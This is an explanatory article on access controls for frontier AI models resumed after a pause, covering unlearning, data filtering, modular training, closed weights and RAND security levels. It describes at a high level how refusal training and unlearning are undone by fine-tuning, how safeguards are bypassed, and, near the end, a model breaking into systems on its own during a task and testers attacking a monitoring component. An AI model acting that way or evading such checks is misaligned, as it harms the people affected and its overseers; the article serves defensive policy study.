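# Access controls on AI models brought back after a pause with dangerous capabilities restricted

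## What a restricted resumption is, and what access controls are

An AI pause is a halt to some or all work on the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Developers may agree on a pause among themselves, or governments may impose one. Frontier models are general-purpose, so a model that drafts letters and fixes programs may also be able to help someone break into a computer network or develop a biological weapon. Unless the pause is permanent, someone has to decide what to bring back and on what terms.

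One way to end a pause is a restricted resumption. Development or deployment restarts on condition that developers remove or block certain named dangerous capabilities, while the model's other abilities become available again. Removal means the model lacks the capability, for example because its developer never trained it on the relevant data. Blocking leaves the capability in the model but prevents its use, through refusals or filters on requests and answers. A general model restricted in either way is a hazard-restricted model.

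A restricted resumption brings a model back into use on the assumption that it is still dangerous, but that the danger lies in capabilities someone can identify and restrict. A full restart would lift every limit, on the ground that the danger was overestimated or that researchers have since dealt with it, while a permanent ban would not allow the model back under any conditions. Because a restricted resumption assumes the danger remains, the restrictions must hold every day the model is in use, long after a regulator has approved the restart. Access controls are the measures that aim to keep them in force. They were tested in practice in 2026, most visibly in the suspension and return of two models from the American company Anthropic that June.

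### What sets off a pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) ties the pause to a danger threshold, a level of performance on dangerous-capability evaluations that triggers a halt. These evaluations test whether a model can, for example, find flaws in software or help develop a weapon. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in service, and holds back related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. The first developer then contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett do not give a number for the danger threshold. They want it to be high because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want it to catch every dangerous model, and they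 do not specify how to balance these aims.

Some companies have written smaller versions of this into their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's promise to pause development and investigate if a model appears to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The review found no provision for withdrawing a model already in use, and suggested that this was likely because Meta releases its models openly.

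Other proposals would restrict AI development before any model fails a test. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the computation used to train any model, possibly for decades, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Under Lifland's plan, development would resume if talks with China fail, as slowly as the competition allows.

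### Exit conditions

An exit condition is a rule for when a pause loosens or ends. Designers need one because a pause gives up benefits, and before signing, a government will want to know how it can get them back. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that this question has had little attention and that some people see the lack of an answer as an obstacle to any agreement. Finke separates relaxation conditions, which loosen the limits by a step, from termination conditions, which end the agreement for good. A restricted resumption is a relaxation.

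Past treaties provide little precedent. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none listing criteria that would void the treaty once met. Most instead deal with states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke then grades candidate conditions by whether they track the actual risk, whether outsiders can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states and whether they have precedent. The first two criteria conflict. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but hardly tracks risk. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks risk better, but states would argue over whether it had happened. One candidate comes close to restricted resumption. It would require a model above a given level of ability to produce no harmful output when paid testers attack it for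 a fixed period. Finke reports that in an early version of such a test, no tester got harmful output on all ten test cases over some 3,000 hours. When the developers opened the system to the public as a challenge, several people managed all ten within five days, so a model that meets the condition on the day of the decision can evidently fail it in the first week of use.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions, which would have to cover catastrophic misuse, rogue AI and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

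A pause may have to end before it is safe to bring models back in full. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause that must keep the hazard below a ceiling after work resumes and must also finish within the pausing side's lead. In one worked case, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of learning, but the lead allows only 12. When there is too little time, bringing models back with their most dangerous capabilities restricted will look attractive to people who would have preferred to wait.

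The most detailed rules on restarting come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence. Its draft treaty appears as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Article IV bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation. States must report runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> in advance to a new agency, which may order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. There are two routes back:

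- A run that the agency has paused waits until the agency deems it safe to proceed.
- A run that a state discovers above the limit must halt, and it "may only resume with approval from the ISIA", the International Superintelligence Agency.

The article gives no criteria for either decision. It allows the agency's executive council to grant exemptions for fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles by a two-thirds vote.

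### Whether the proposals specify access controls

Alaga and Schuett go furthest, asking developers not to release frontier models openly, to guard a contained model against theft and, after the investigation, perhaps to deploy it only in stages and with limits on who can use it, how, and whether it can reach the internet. They offer these as examples and set no standard for any of them. They also suggest that the safety threshold for restarting might be higher than the danger threshold, so that a model would have to pass harder and more varied tests to return than the ones it failed. Depending on the version of the scheme, each developer alone, the developers together, a shared auditor or a regulator would judge whether it had met the safety threshold.

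Finke proposes no access controls, and the MIRI draft contains no rules on verifying customers or licensing uses. The draft's exemptions resemble domain licences, but they govern what a developer may train and do not specify who may use the resulting model. Its inspectors check computer chips for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues, whose report sets out a revised version of the same agreement, list "strong misuse and proliferation controls" among possible conditions for lifting the restrictions but do not describe them.

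The reason for the omission is that these treaty designs aim to prevent dangerous models from being created, while letting people go on using the models that already exist. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments must watch how people run it, on small groups of chips as well as large ones. Barnett expects this to be so hard that never training the model would be far easier. A restricted resumption that relies on blocking starts from the situation Barnett wants to avoid, in which the dangerous model already exists.

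### Weights, servers and fine-tuning

A trained model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Copying them is easy. By Barnett's figures, the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes a single cluster of a few chips.

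With open weights, the developer publishes the file containing the model's weights, and anyone can download it. With closed weights, the developer keeps the file and runs the model on its own servers. Users type into a web page, or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), and receive only the answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which changes its behaviour at a fraction of the original cost. It can be used to make a model write a hospital's discharge letters, for example, or to make it stop refusing requests.

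Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers, so that the new model acquires some of the existing one's capabilities. It does not require a copy of the existing model's weights.

### Structured access

The idea behind access controls is called structured access, and its founding text is Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane observed that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Debate in the field had concentrated on the file, and so on which research to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane thought this was a poor way to govern a technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of disclosure enables only the good ones. For example, Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried that it would say offensive things. Users could do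 nothing with the model until they found substitute code online, after which they could use it without restriction.

Structured access lets people use a model without giving them enough information to rebuild it. Shevlane compares it to laboratories that print DNA to order and screen each order first. It needs two layers of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They can be part of the software or of the procedure around it. For example, a developer who does not want its model making medical diagnoses can remove medical text from the training data, or can vet customers and turn away those who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to escape the use controls. Without them, use controls are worth little, because a user with the weights can retrain the model to learn what its developer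 left out.

Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered from 2020 through an API. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered safe, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, and it could change these decisions later. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter account by Shevlane, connects this ability to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that the effects of a technology often become clear only when it is too late to reverse them. A developer that runs the model itself can still withdraw it or narrow its scope.

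Shevlane accepted the objection that access controls could give AI companies more power, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Building on that answer, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a scheme in which public bodies, rather than developers, decide which classes of user may access which classes of model.

### The four access controls

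Closed weights are the first control, and the others depend on them. They prevent users from altering the model or running it where the developer can't monitor it. According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts its model can limit the rate of requests, repair safeguards, cut off a user or retire the model. It can't do any of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded.

A domain-limited licence permits use of a model only in a stated field or for a stated purpose, such as drug discovery or the defence of a company's own network. The aim is to keep a capability with a legitimate use from being used for other purposes. Shevlane set licences aside as a legal matter but noted that developers could combine them with structured access.

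Customer verification means establishing who a user is, and sometimes what they intend to do, before granting access. It keeps out people with no good reason to use a capability and makes it harder for banned users to return under a new name. The practice comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules are used to combat money laundering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes applying these rules to buyers of computing power during a pause, to check who trains models rather than who uses them, as access controls do. Verification also makes trusted access programmes possible, in which vetted users receive a version of a model with fewer safeguards.

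Usage monitoring means inspecting the requests sent to a model and the answers it gives. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, do most of this work, flagging or blocking content that appears dangerous. Monitoring catches misuse by customers who passed the earlier checks. It can also reveal jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

### What reliance on the controls requires

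A policymaker who lets a paused model return needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two forms. An inability case is an argument that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. A control case is an argument that safeguards will stop people from making the model do it, even though it can. Successfully removing a capability supports an inability case, at least while the weights stay closed. Blocking the capability can support only a control case, which depends on the access controls.

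*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out the claims a reader must accept for a control case to hold. Tests must give a cautious estimate of the risk a month ahead, and the safeguards tested must be no stronger than those in real use. When risk rises towards the agreed limit, the developer must correct the deployment within a set time, which is one month in the example. The safeguards must also stay in place and remain effective while the model is in service.

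A restart first requires confidence that the weights will not leak. A month to correct a mistake may be enough for an access leak, in which someone gains unauthorised use through the developer's servers and the developer can shut them out. It does not help with a weight leak, in which someone obtains a copy of the weights. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, and even if only a small group received a copy, it is hard to show that they did not pass it on.

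The policymaker must also believe that the safeguards hold against people trying to defeat them. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. At that rate, much depends on whether the developer notices the attempts and acts on them, and whether anyone can force it to act if it would rather keep a paying customer.

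Both the risk of a restricted model and the value of its restrictions depend partly on what rivals release, which the developer can't control. If a rival offers the same capability without restriction, the restricted model's marginal risk (the danger it adds to what people can already do with other tools) may be small, but the restriction then protects very little. So the case for a restart has to include an estimate of how soon others will catch up.

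Access controls do not have to be perfect, and how much confidence in them is needed depends on the capability. An occasional failure may be tolerable where the harm is limited and the developer can cut off the user, but the same failure rate is a reason to keep the pause where a single successful misuse could cause mass deaths.

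## Why a restriction may not hold without access controls

The argument that a restriction cannot hold without access controls has four premises:

1. The dangerous capability is still in the model, or someone can cheaply restore it.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can restore it.
3. Blocking works only while the developer stands between the user and the model.
4. Some legitimate users need the capability, so the developer cannot take it away from everyone.

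If these premises are true, a developer that brings a model back has to keep the weights to itself, find out who its customers are and watch how they use the model. The main objection is that removing the dangerous capabilities would make these controls unnecessary, because nobody would have to screen the users of a model that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. The strength of this objection depends on how thoroughly developers can remove a capability, which varies a great deal between methods.

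### Refusal training and unlearning

Developers usually restrict a finished model through refusal training. They train it on dangerous requests paired with refusals, adjusting its weights until it refuses similar requests. This blocks the answers but leaves the knowledge behind them in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, relays the argument that such training often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities the model still has.

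In unlearning, the developer changes a finished model's weights to try to remove particular knowledge. A widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity towards random values when it processes dangerous text and is designed to leave it unchanged on other text. The results have been disappointing. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, fine-tuning an RMU-treated model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. The survey also cites the conclusion that unlearning is about as fragile as refusal training, because both mainly hide knowledge rather than remove it.

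*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that distinguishes hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. The researchers used RMU, an unlearning method, to suppress cybersecurity knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They then fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the suppressed material and tested it on the remaining fifth, which overlapped as little as possible with the rest. Since the fine-tuning did not supply the answers, any recovery had to come from knowledge still in the weights. RMU cut the model's score on the multiple-choice questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and fine-tuning raised it back to 54.6%.

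Xiao and colleagues traced this to the way a model represents text internally, as long lists of numbers. These numbers vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Standard unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, and fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. Their analysis puts the share reversed along direction k at roughly

1 − exp(−c σ<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> T)

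where σ<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance along that direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a positive constant. With a large variance the share approaches 1 within a few steps. With a small variance it stays near 0 for a long time.

They therefore aimed the unlearning at the minor directions. In their best variant, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell to 25.9% and rose only to 31.6% after the same attack, while the model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed. This is the best evidence against the claim that an unlearned capability always comes back with little effort. However, the variant combined three techniques, and adding the new technique to RMU alone made almost no difference (53.9% after the attack). The variant has also been tested against only one kind of attack, on a fairly small model. A regulator would want other teams to try to break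 it before treating the capability as removed.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid the problem by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models this way from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). Their filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". The strict version removed every document with two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier for further review. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

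The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words and fragments of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

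Filtering whole documents is crude because an otherwise harmless document can contain a dangerous passage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to test for weapons knowledge, so they removed medical content as a stand-in. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model could with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

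Filtering also made the knowledge harder to restore than unlearning did, although estimates of the difference vary. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider gap for document filtering in a much smaller model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that model's knowledge of biology took 13 million tokens after RMU and 85 to 92 million after document filtering.

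These results weaken the first premise, because a capability that depends on specialised knowledge can be truly absent from a model, and restoring it then takes more than a few examples. But three things limit how far a restricted resumption could rely on filtering.

A developer has to filter training data before training, so filtering cannot help with a model that already existed when the pause began. The developer would have to train a replacement, and until then could only use unlearning or blocking.

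Hazardous documents are also difficult to label accurately. Shilov and colleagues point out that when O'Brien's classifier caught 98% of the hazardous biology documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer who wants to keep more of the harmless material has to let more of the dangerous material through.

The third limit is that some dangerous capabilities do not come from an identifiable body of text. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Filtering out security manuals would probably not have prevented it, and filtering out code would have made the model useless for programming.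 O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, a description that fits knowledge of particular viruses much better than it fits hacking.

### Gradient-routed modules

Filtering produces one model that lacks the capability for every user. A developer that also wants a version for vaccine researchers has to train a second model, and perhaps a third for people who defend computer networks. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, to get all these versions from one training run.

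GRAM develops an idea from *Gradient Routing* (2024). During training, a model predicts text, and an algorithm calculates how to change each weight to improve the prediction. The results are called gradients. Gradient routing lets the developer choose which weights to change based on the text's subject.

A standard language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block of artificial neurons. GRAM keeps this block as the core module and adds several smaller blocks beside it, the auxiliary modules, one for each dual-use field. In the main experiment the fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each auxiliary module was a tenth as wide as the core. The output of this part of the layer is the sum of the modules that are switched on:

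h<sub>out</sub> = m<sub>1</sub>E<sub>1</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>) + m<sub>2</sub>E<sub>2</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>) + … + m<sub>N</sub>E<sub>N</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>)

Here h<sub>in</sub> is the input, E<sub>1</sub> is the core module and E<sub>2</sub> to E<sub>N</sub> are the auxiliary modules. Each m is a switch that is either 1 or 0, and the core's switch is always 1.

The developer labels the training data by subject and feeds it to the model in batches. What changes depends on the batch:

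- For a virology batch, the core and the virology module are on. The virology module always changes. The core and the other shared parts of the model change only some of the time (in the main experiment, half the time).
- For a batch of general text, the core is on and always changes. Sometimes (one time in five in the main experiment) a randomly chosen auxiliary module is also on and changes with it. This makes the core work well whether or not other modules are on.

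The modules for other fields stay off and do not change, so most of what the model learns specifically about virology ends up in the virology module. The developer removes the capability by setting that module's switch to 0 in every layer, and gives it to a virologist by setting the switch back to 1.

### Measuring what GRAM removes

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. They compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data, and ask how much of its training the baseline needed to do equally well in a given field. Performance here means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a model M and a field's dataset D, the ratio is

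CR(M, D) = L<sup>−1</sup>(ℓ(M, D)) / L<sup>−1</sup>(ℓ(M<sub>BL</sub>, D))

where ℓ is the loss, M<sub>BL</sub> is the baseline, and L<sup>−1</sup> converts a loss into the number of training steps the baseline took to reach it. The baseline itself scores 1. A restricted model should score about 1 in the fields it keeps and as low as possible in the fields it has lost.

In one test, the researchers trained small models on children's stories and treated four story topics as capabilities. With its module for alien stories on and its module for deadline stories off, the GRAM model scored 0.99 on alien stories and 0.61 on deadline stories. A score of 0.61 means that it predicted deadline stories only as well as the baseline did 61% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data scored 0.99 and 0.65 on the same two topics.

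Stories about deadlines share most of their vocabulary and grammar with other stories, so a model can predict them fairly well without having seen any. This helps explain why a ratio of 0.61 looks weak beside Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000.

The average results on the children's stories also show what happened when the researchers tried to restore the removed topics by fine-tuning on 128 short passages from each:

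| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and filtering gave nearly the same results. Unlearning removed less to begin with, and fine-tuning restored almost all of it.

GRAM again came close to filtering when tested on the four dual-use fields in models of 800 million parameters. A simpler method, training a model on filtered data and then fitting a small add-on for each field, also came close. Unlike the GRAM modules, the add-ons interfered with one another when several were on at once.

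GRAM also did better than filtering and the add-ons when the researchers hid half of the labels. Its compute ratio in the removed fields was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both of the other methods. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a field, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. If this holds in larger models, it would make the labelling problem much easier.

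They repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, each time keeping virology and removing the other three fields. GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout. General performance held steady, while the ratio in the removed fields fell as the models grew. The researchers suggest that small models gain mostly from learning how language works, which any text can teach, while larger models gain more from specialised knowledge and so lose more when it is missing. The evidence is thinner at 2 and 5 billion parameters, where the researchers trained only one model of each kind. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also did unexpectedly well in virology, which they attribute to a change in the training procedure.

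GRAM needed about a fifth as much training as filtering because the researchers wanted five versions of the model, one with only general abilities and one for each of the four fields. Filtering needs a separate training run for each version, while GRAM needs one run in total, so the saving grows with the number of versions. A developer that wants only one restricted model would save nothing.

The test of whether removed capabilities could be restored was mild. In the dual-use experiments, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 passages from each removed field, about half a million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues used the same amount for every model size, so it was a smaller share of the larger models' training data, which may explain part of the improvement with size. They say they were modelling an attacker with limited means, and they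 expect more data or computing power to restore some of the capability even in filtered models.

They list other limits too. Nobody knows whether the trend continues in frontier models, or how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, affects the separation between modules. Dangerous and useful capabilities may also overlap too much for any method to separate them. The cybersecurity result deserves particular caution because the data consisted of research papers and the measure was how well the model predicted them. A model can predict such papers poorly and still be able to break into a network.

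### What someone with the weights can do

Even if a developer has removed a capability, someone with a copy of the weights may be able to restore it. One objection is that this takes substantial resources if the training data was filtered well. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is not a major obstacle. Each of their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand. They think it is harder to find good training material. The dataset they used contained only fairly harmless text, yet making it and its companion datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000. Instructions for making weapons would be harder to collect.

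This would probably stop an individual working alone, but not a government or a well-funded group. A group that can assemble such a dataset already has much of the expertise, so the restored model helps it less. The greater danger is that the group publishes the altered weights, because everyone else can then use the restored capability without repeating the work. The second premise is therefore too strong. For filtered models, it should be that some holders of the weights can restore the capability and that one of them may be enough.

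With GRAM, the risk from a leak depends on whether the leaked file includes the auxiliary modules. The complete set of weights does, and Roland and colleagues found that turning a module back on returned its capability to the baseline level, so a thief with that file would not have to fine-tune anything. If the developer deletes the modules before releasing the weights, as they suggest for open models, the capability should be about as hard to restore as in a filtered model. Keeping a switched-off module on a server therefore falls between removing the capability and blocking it. A user cannot turn the module on by rewording a request, a clear advantage over a refusal, but the capability is still in the developer's files.

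### Documents and tools supplied by the user

A removed capability can also return without any change to the weights. A user can paste in a document containing facts that were left out of the model's training data, or the model can retrieve them with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the relevant summary. Shilov and colleagues expect the same weakness in their own method, which is closely related to GRAM.

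O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the document can read it without help. This argument is fair when the answer is a single fact in a short summary, but less convincing when the user has fifty technical papers and needs them explained and combined. A model with strong general abilities might do this well even if its training data left out the whole field. The test does not show whether it could, because the questions were easy for non-experts who had the summary in front of them.

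Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, made it harder for models to use the summaries. Combined with filtering, it also improved resistance to several other attacks. But all the defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the documents. Only someone with the weights, or with permission to fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, can do both. Keeping the weights closed and checking what users send to the model therefore remain useful even after removal.

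### Blocking when the developer is absent

The third premise is easiest to support for classifiers, which usually run as separate programs on the developer's servers. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Refusals are part of the model, so a downloaded copy still has them, but a small amount of fine-tuning removes them.

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards into the weights that withstand tampering, which could let a restriction hold without access controls. So far they have had little success. O'Brien and colleagues report that people can consistently undo existing techniques with several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. When they fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection from circuit breaking rapidly wore off, while models trained on filtered data were unaffected. A hospital that adapted a protected model to write discharge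 letters might therefore remove its safeguards without meaning to.

The opposite objection is that blocking often fails even when the developer is present. The *International AI Safety Report* found that it often fails against skilled attackers, and Rathi and Radford note that easy bypasses defeat classifiers as well. But the premise is only that blocking needs the developer, and that can be true even if the developer's presence is not enough. A developer that hosts the model can at least respond when a safeguard fails.

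### Users who need the capability

If nobody had a good reason to use a dangerous capability, a developer could remove it as far as possible and would not need to decide who should get it. This may be the right policy for some capabilities. It is hard to see, for example, why a general model should contain detailed instructions for spreading a pathogen.

Cybersecurity is different, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, notes that AI's cyber capabilities could significantly strengthen defence. Developers have kept the capability and restricted who can use it. Anthropic experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training, but when it released the model in April 2026, it still added safeguards that block high-risk requests and set up a verification programme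 for security professionals.

Two later models show the same choice more plainly. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5, released for general use in June 2026, and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. The company lifted the safeguards in some areas for Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Selected biology researchers also received access, according to TechSpot. The public version therefore has the capability too, and only its safeguards keep people from using it.

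A critic could agree that defenders and researchers need the capability but argue that they should get it from a separate source. Several designs would allow this. With GRAM, the developer turns on a module for approved users. Shilov and colleagues' method produces a full and a restricted model from a single training run. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use knowledge only when a trusted user is asking.

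All three would make the public version safer, because someone who bypassed the restriction would gain less, though each requires the developer to decide whom to trust and to keep the fuller version from everyone else. Removing a capability from the public version can therefore reduce the people who need checking from every customer to a small group of specialists, but some checking will still be needed unless society is willing to do without the capability.

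The main objection is therefore partly right. Filtering could replace much of the customer verification and monitoring for specialised knowledge that few people need. Developers have no comparable way to restrict hacking, or to restrict any model trained before the pause, so in those cases the restriction depends on access controls.

### Hazards that access controls do not reach

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue that policymakers who considered only how people might misuse Mythos Preview asked too narrow a question. Verma and Tkeshelashvili also ask what a highly capable model will do by itself when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits.

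Access controls do little to prevent harmful actions that the model takes without the user asking for them. Verifying a customer establishes that the person is honest, which does not help if the model breaks into another system to finish an ordinary task. A licence limited to one field also binds only the customer and does not change the model's behaviour. Closed weights let the developer shut the model down, but only if the developer notices the problem. Monitoring is the most useful of the four, but only if it is designed to cover the model's actions as well as the user's requests.

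Anthropic treats the two problems separately. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) deals with harm that Mythos Preview might cause through its own misaligned behaviour. Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it.

Removing a capability helps somewhat more, since a model that lacks a skill cannot use it on its own initiative either. But removal leaves the model's inclinations in place. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering training data seems to work for scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text. In some experiments by other researchers, models trained without toxic material were easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. A developer has no obvious set of documents to delete that would stop a model from working around a restriction.

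Customer access controls also do little to limit the developer's own use of a model. Its staff have the weights, can run the version without safeguards and do not go through customer verification. If the company uses GRAM, its internal copy has every module available. An employee could misuse that copy, or the model could cause damage inside the company's own network. These risks begin during training and internal testing, before there are any customers. A regulator that allows development to restart would need separate rules for that period, covering who inside the company may run the model and what it may connect to.

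## Closed weights and the risk of leaks

Removal and blocking are more robust while the developer keeps the weights to itself. The other three access controls hardly work otherwise, because each takes effect at the developer's servers. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without an account and without sending the developer any requests, so the developer can't verify who they are or monitor their use. A licence may still legally bind that person if they got the copy by agreement, but the developer can't detect or stop a breach.

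Magic, a company that builds coding models, acknowledges in its safety policy that its refusals, monitoring and other safeguards generally depend on the models being "securely in our possession". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the testing organisation METR, quotes this statement.

Stealing the weights is also the cheapest way to get a frontier model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, points out that reproducing a model without them takes the training data, the algorithms and the computing power. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the thief might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated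 that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

### Weight leaks and access leaks

An access leak might start with a stolen password or a supplier's account. Once the developer notices, it can cancel the password, close the account or, at worst, switch the model off for everybody. If it keeps records of requests, it can also see what the intruder asked and warn the people most at risk.

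After a weight leak, the developer has none of these options, because switching off the original does not affect the thief's copy or any copies made from it. RAND adds that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public.

The best-known example is Meta's language model LLaMA. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and by March the files were circulating online. Meta had already handed out copies, so nobody needed to break into its computers. RAND cites the episode as an irreversible leak of a leading model, and counts a leak from the French company Mistral, reported in January 2024, as arguably another.

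The damage from a weight leak depends partly on who has the weights. An intelligence service that stole them would have a reason not to share them, because sharing would give away its advantage. The restriction would then fail against one government but still hold for most other people. A criminal group might sell or publish the weights, and after that the restriction would protect nobody. Weights stolen by a government may also leak further, since RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security.

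### The RAND security levels

RAND's report, now the common reference point for this subject, sorts defences by the attackers they can stop. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from password theft to bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which includes the measures of the levels below it:

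- **SL1** should stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers. It consists of ordinary good practice, such as logins that need more than a password and a record of who opens sensitive files.
- **SL2** should stop professional hackers who make a moderate effort or are not aiming at this company in particular. The developer keeps the weights on servers and off its employees' own devices, and outsiders review its security.
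- **SL3** should stop criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and the company's own employees. Few people have access to the weights, and they work through software designed to make copying difficult.
- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can carry out more than 100 such operations a year. The developer isolates the machines that store the weights and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave them.
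- **SL5** should stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states.

The step from SL2 to SL3 is particularly important for a restricted resumption because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

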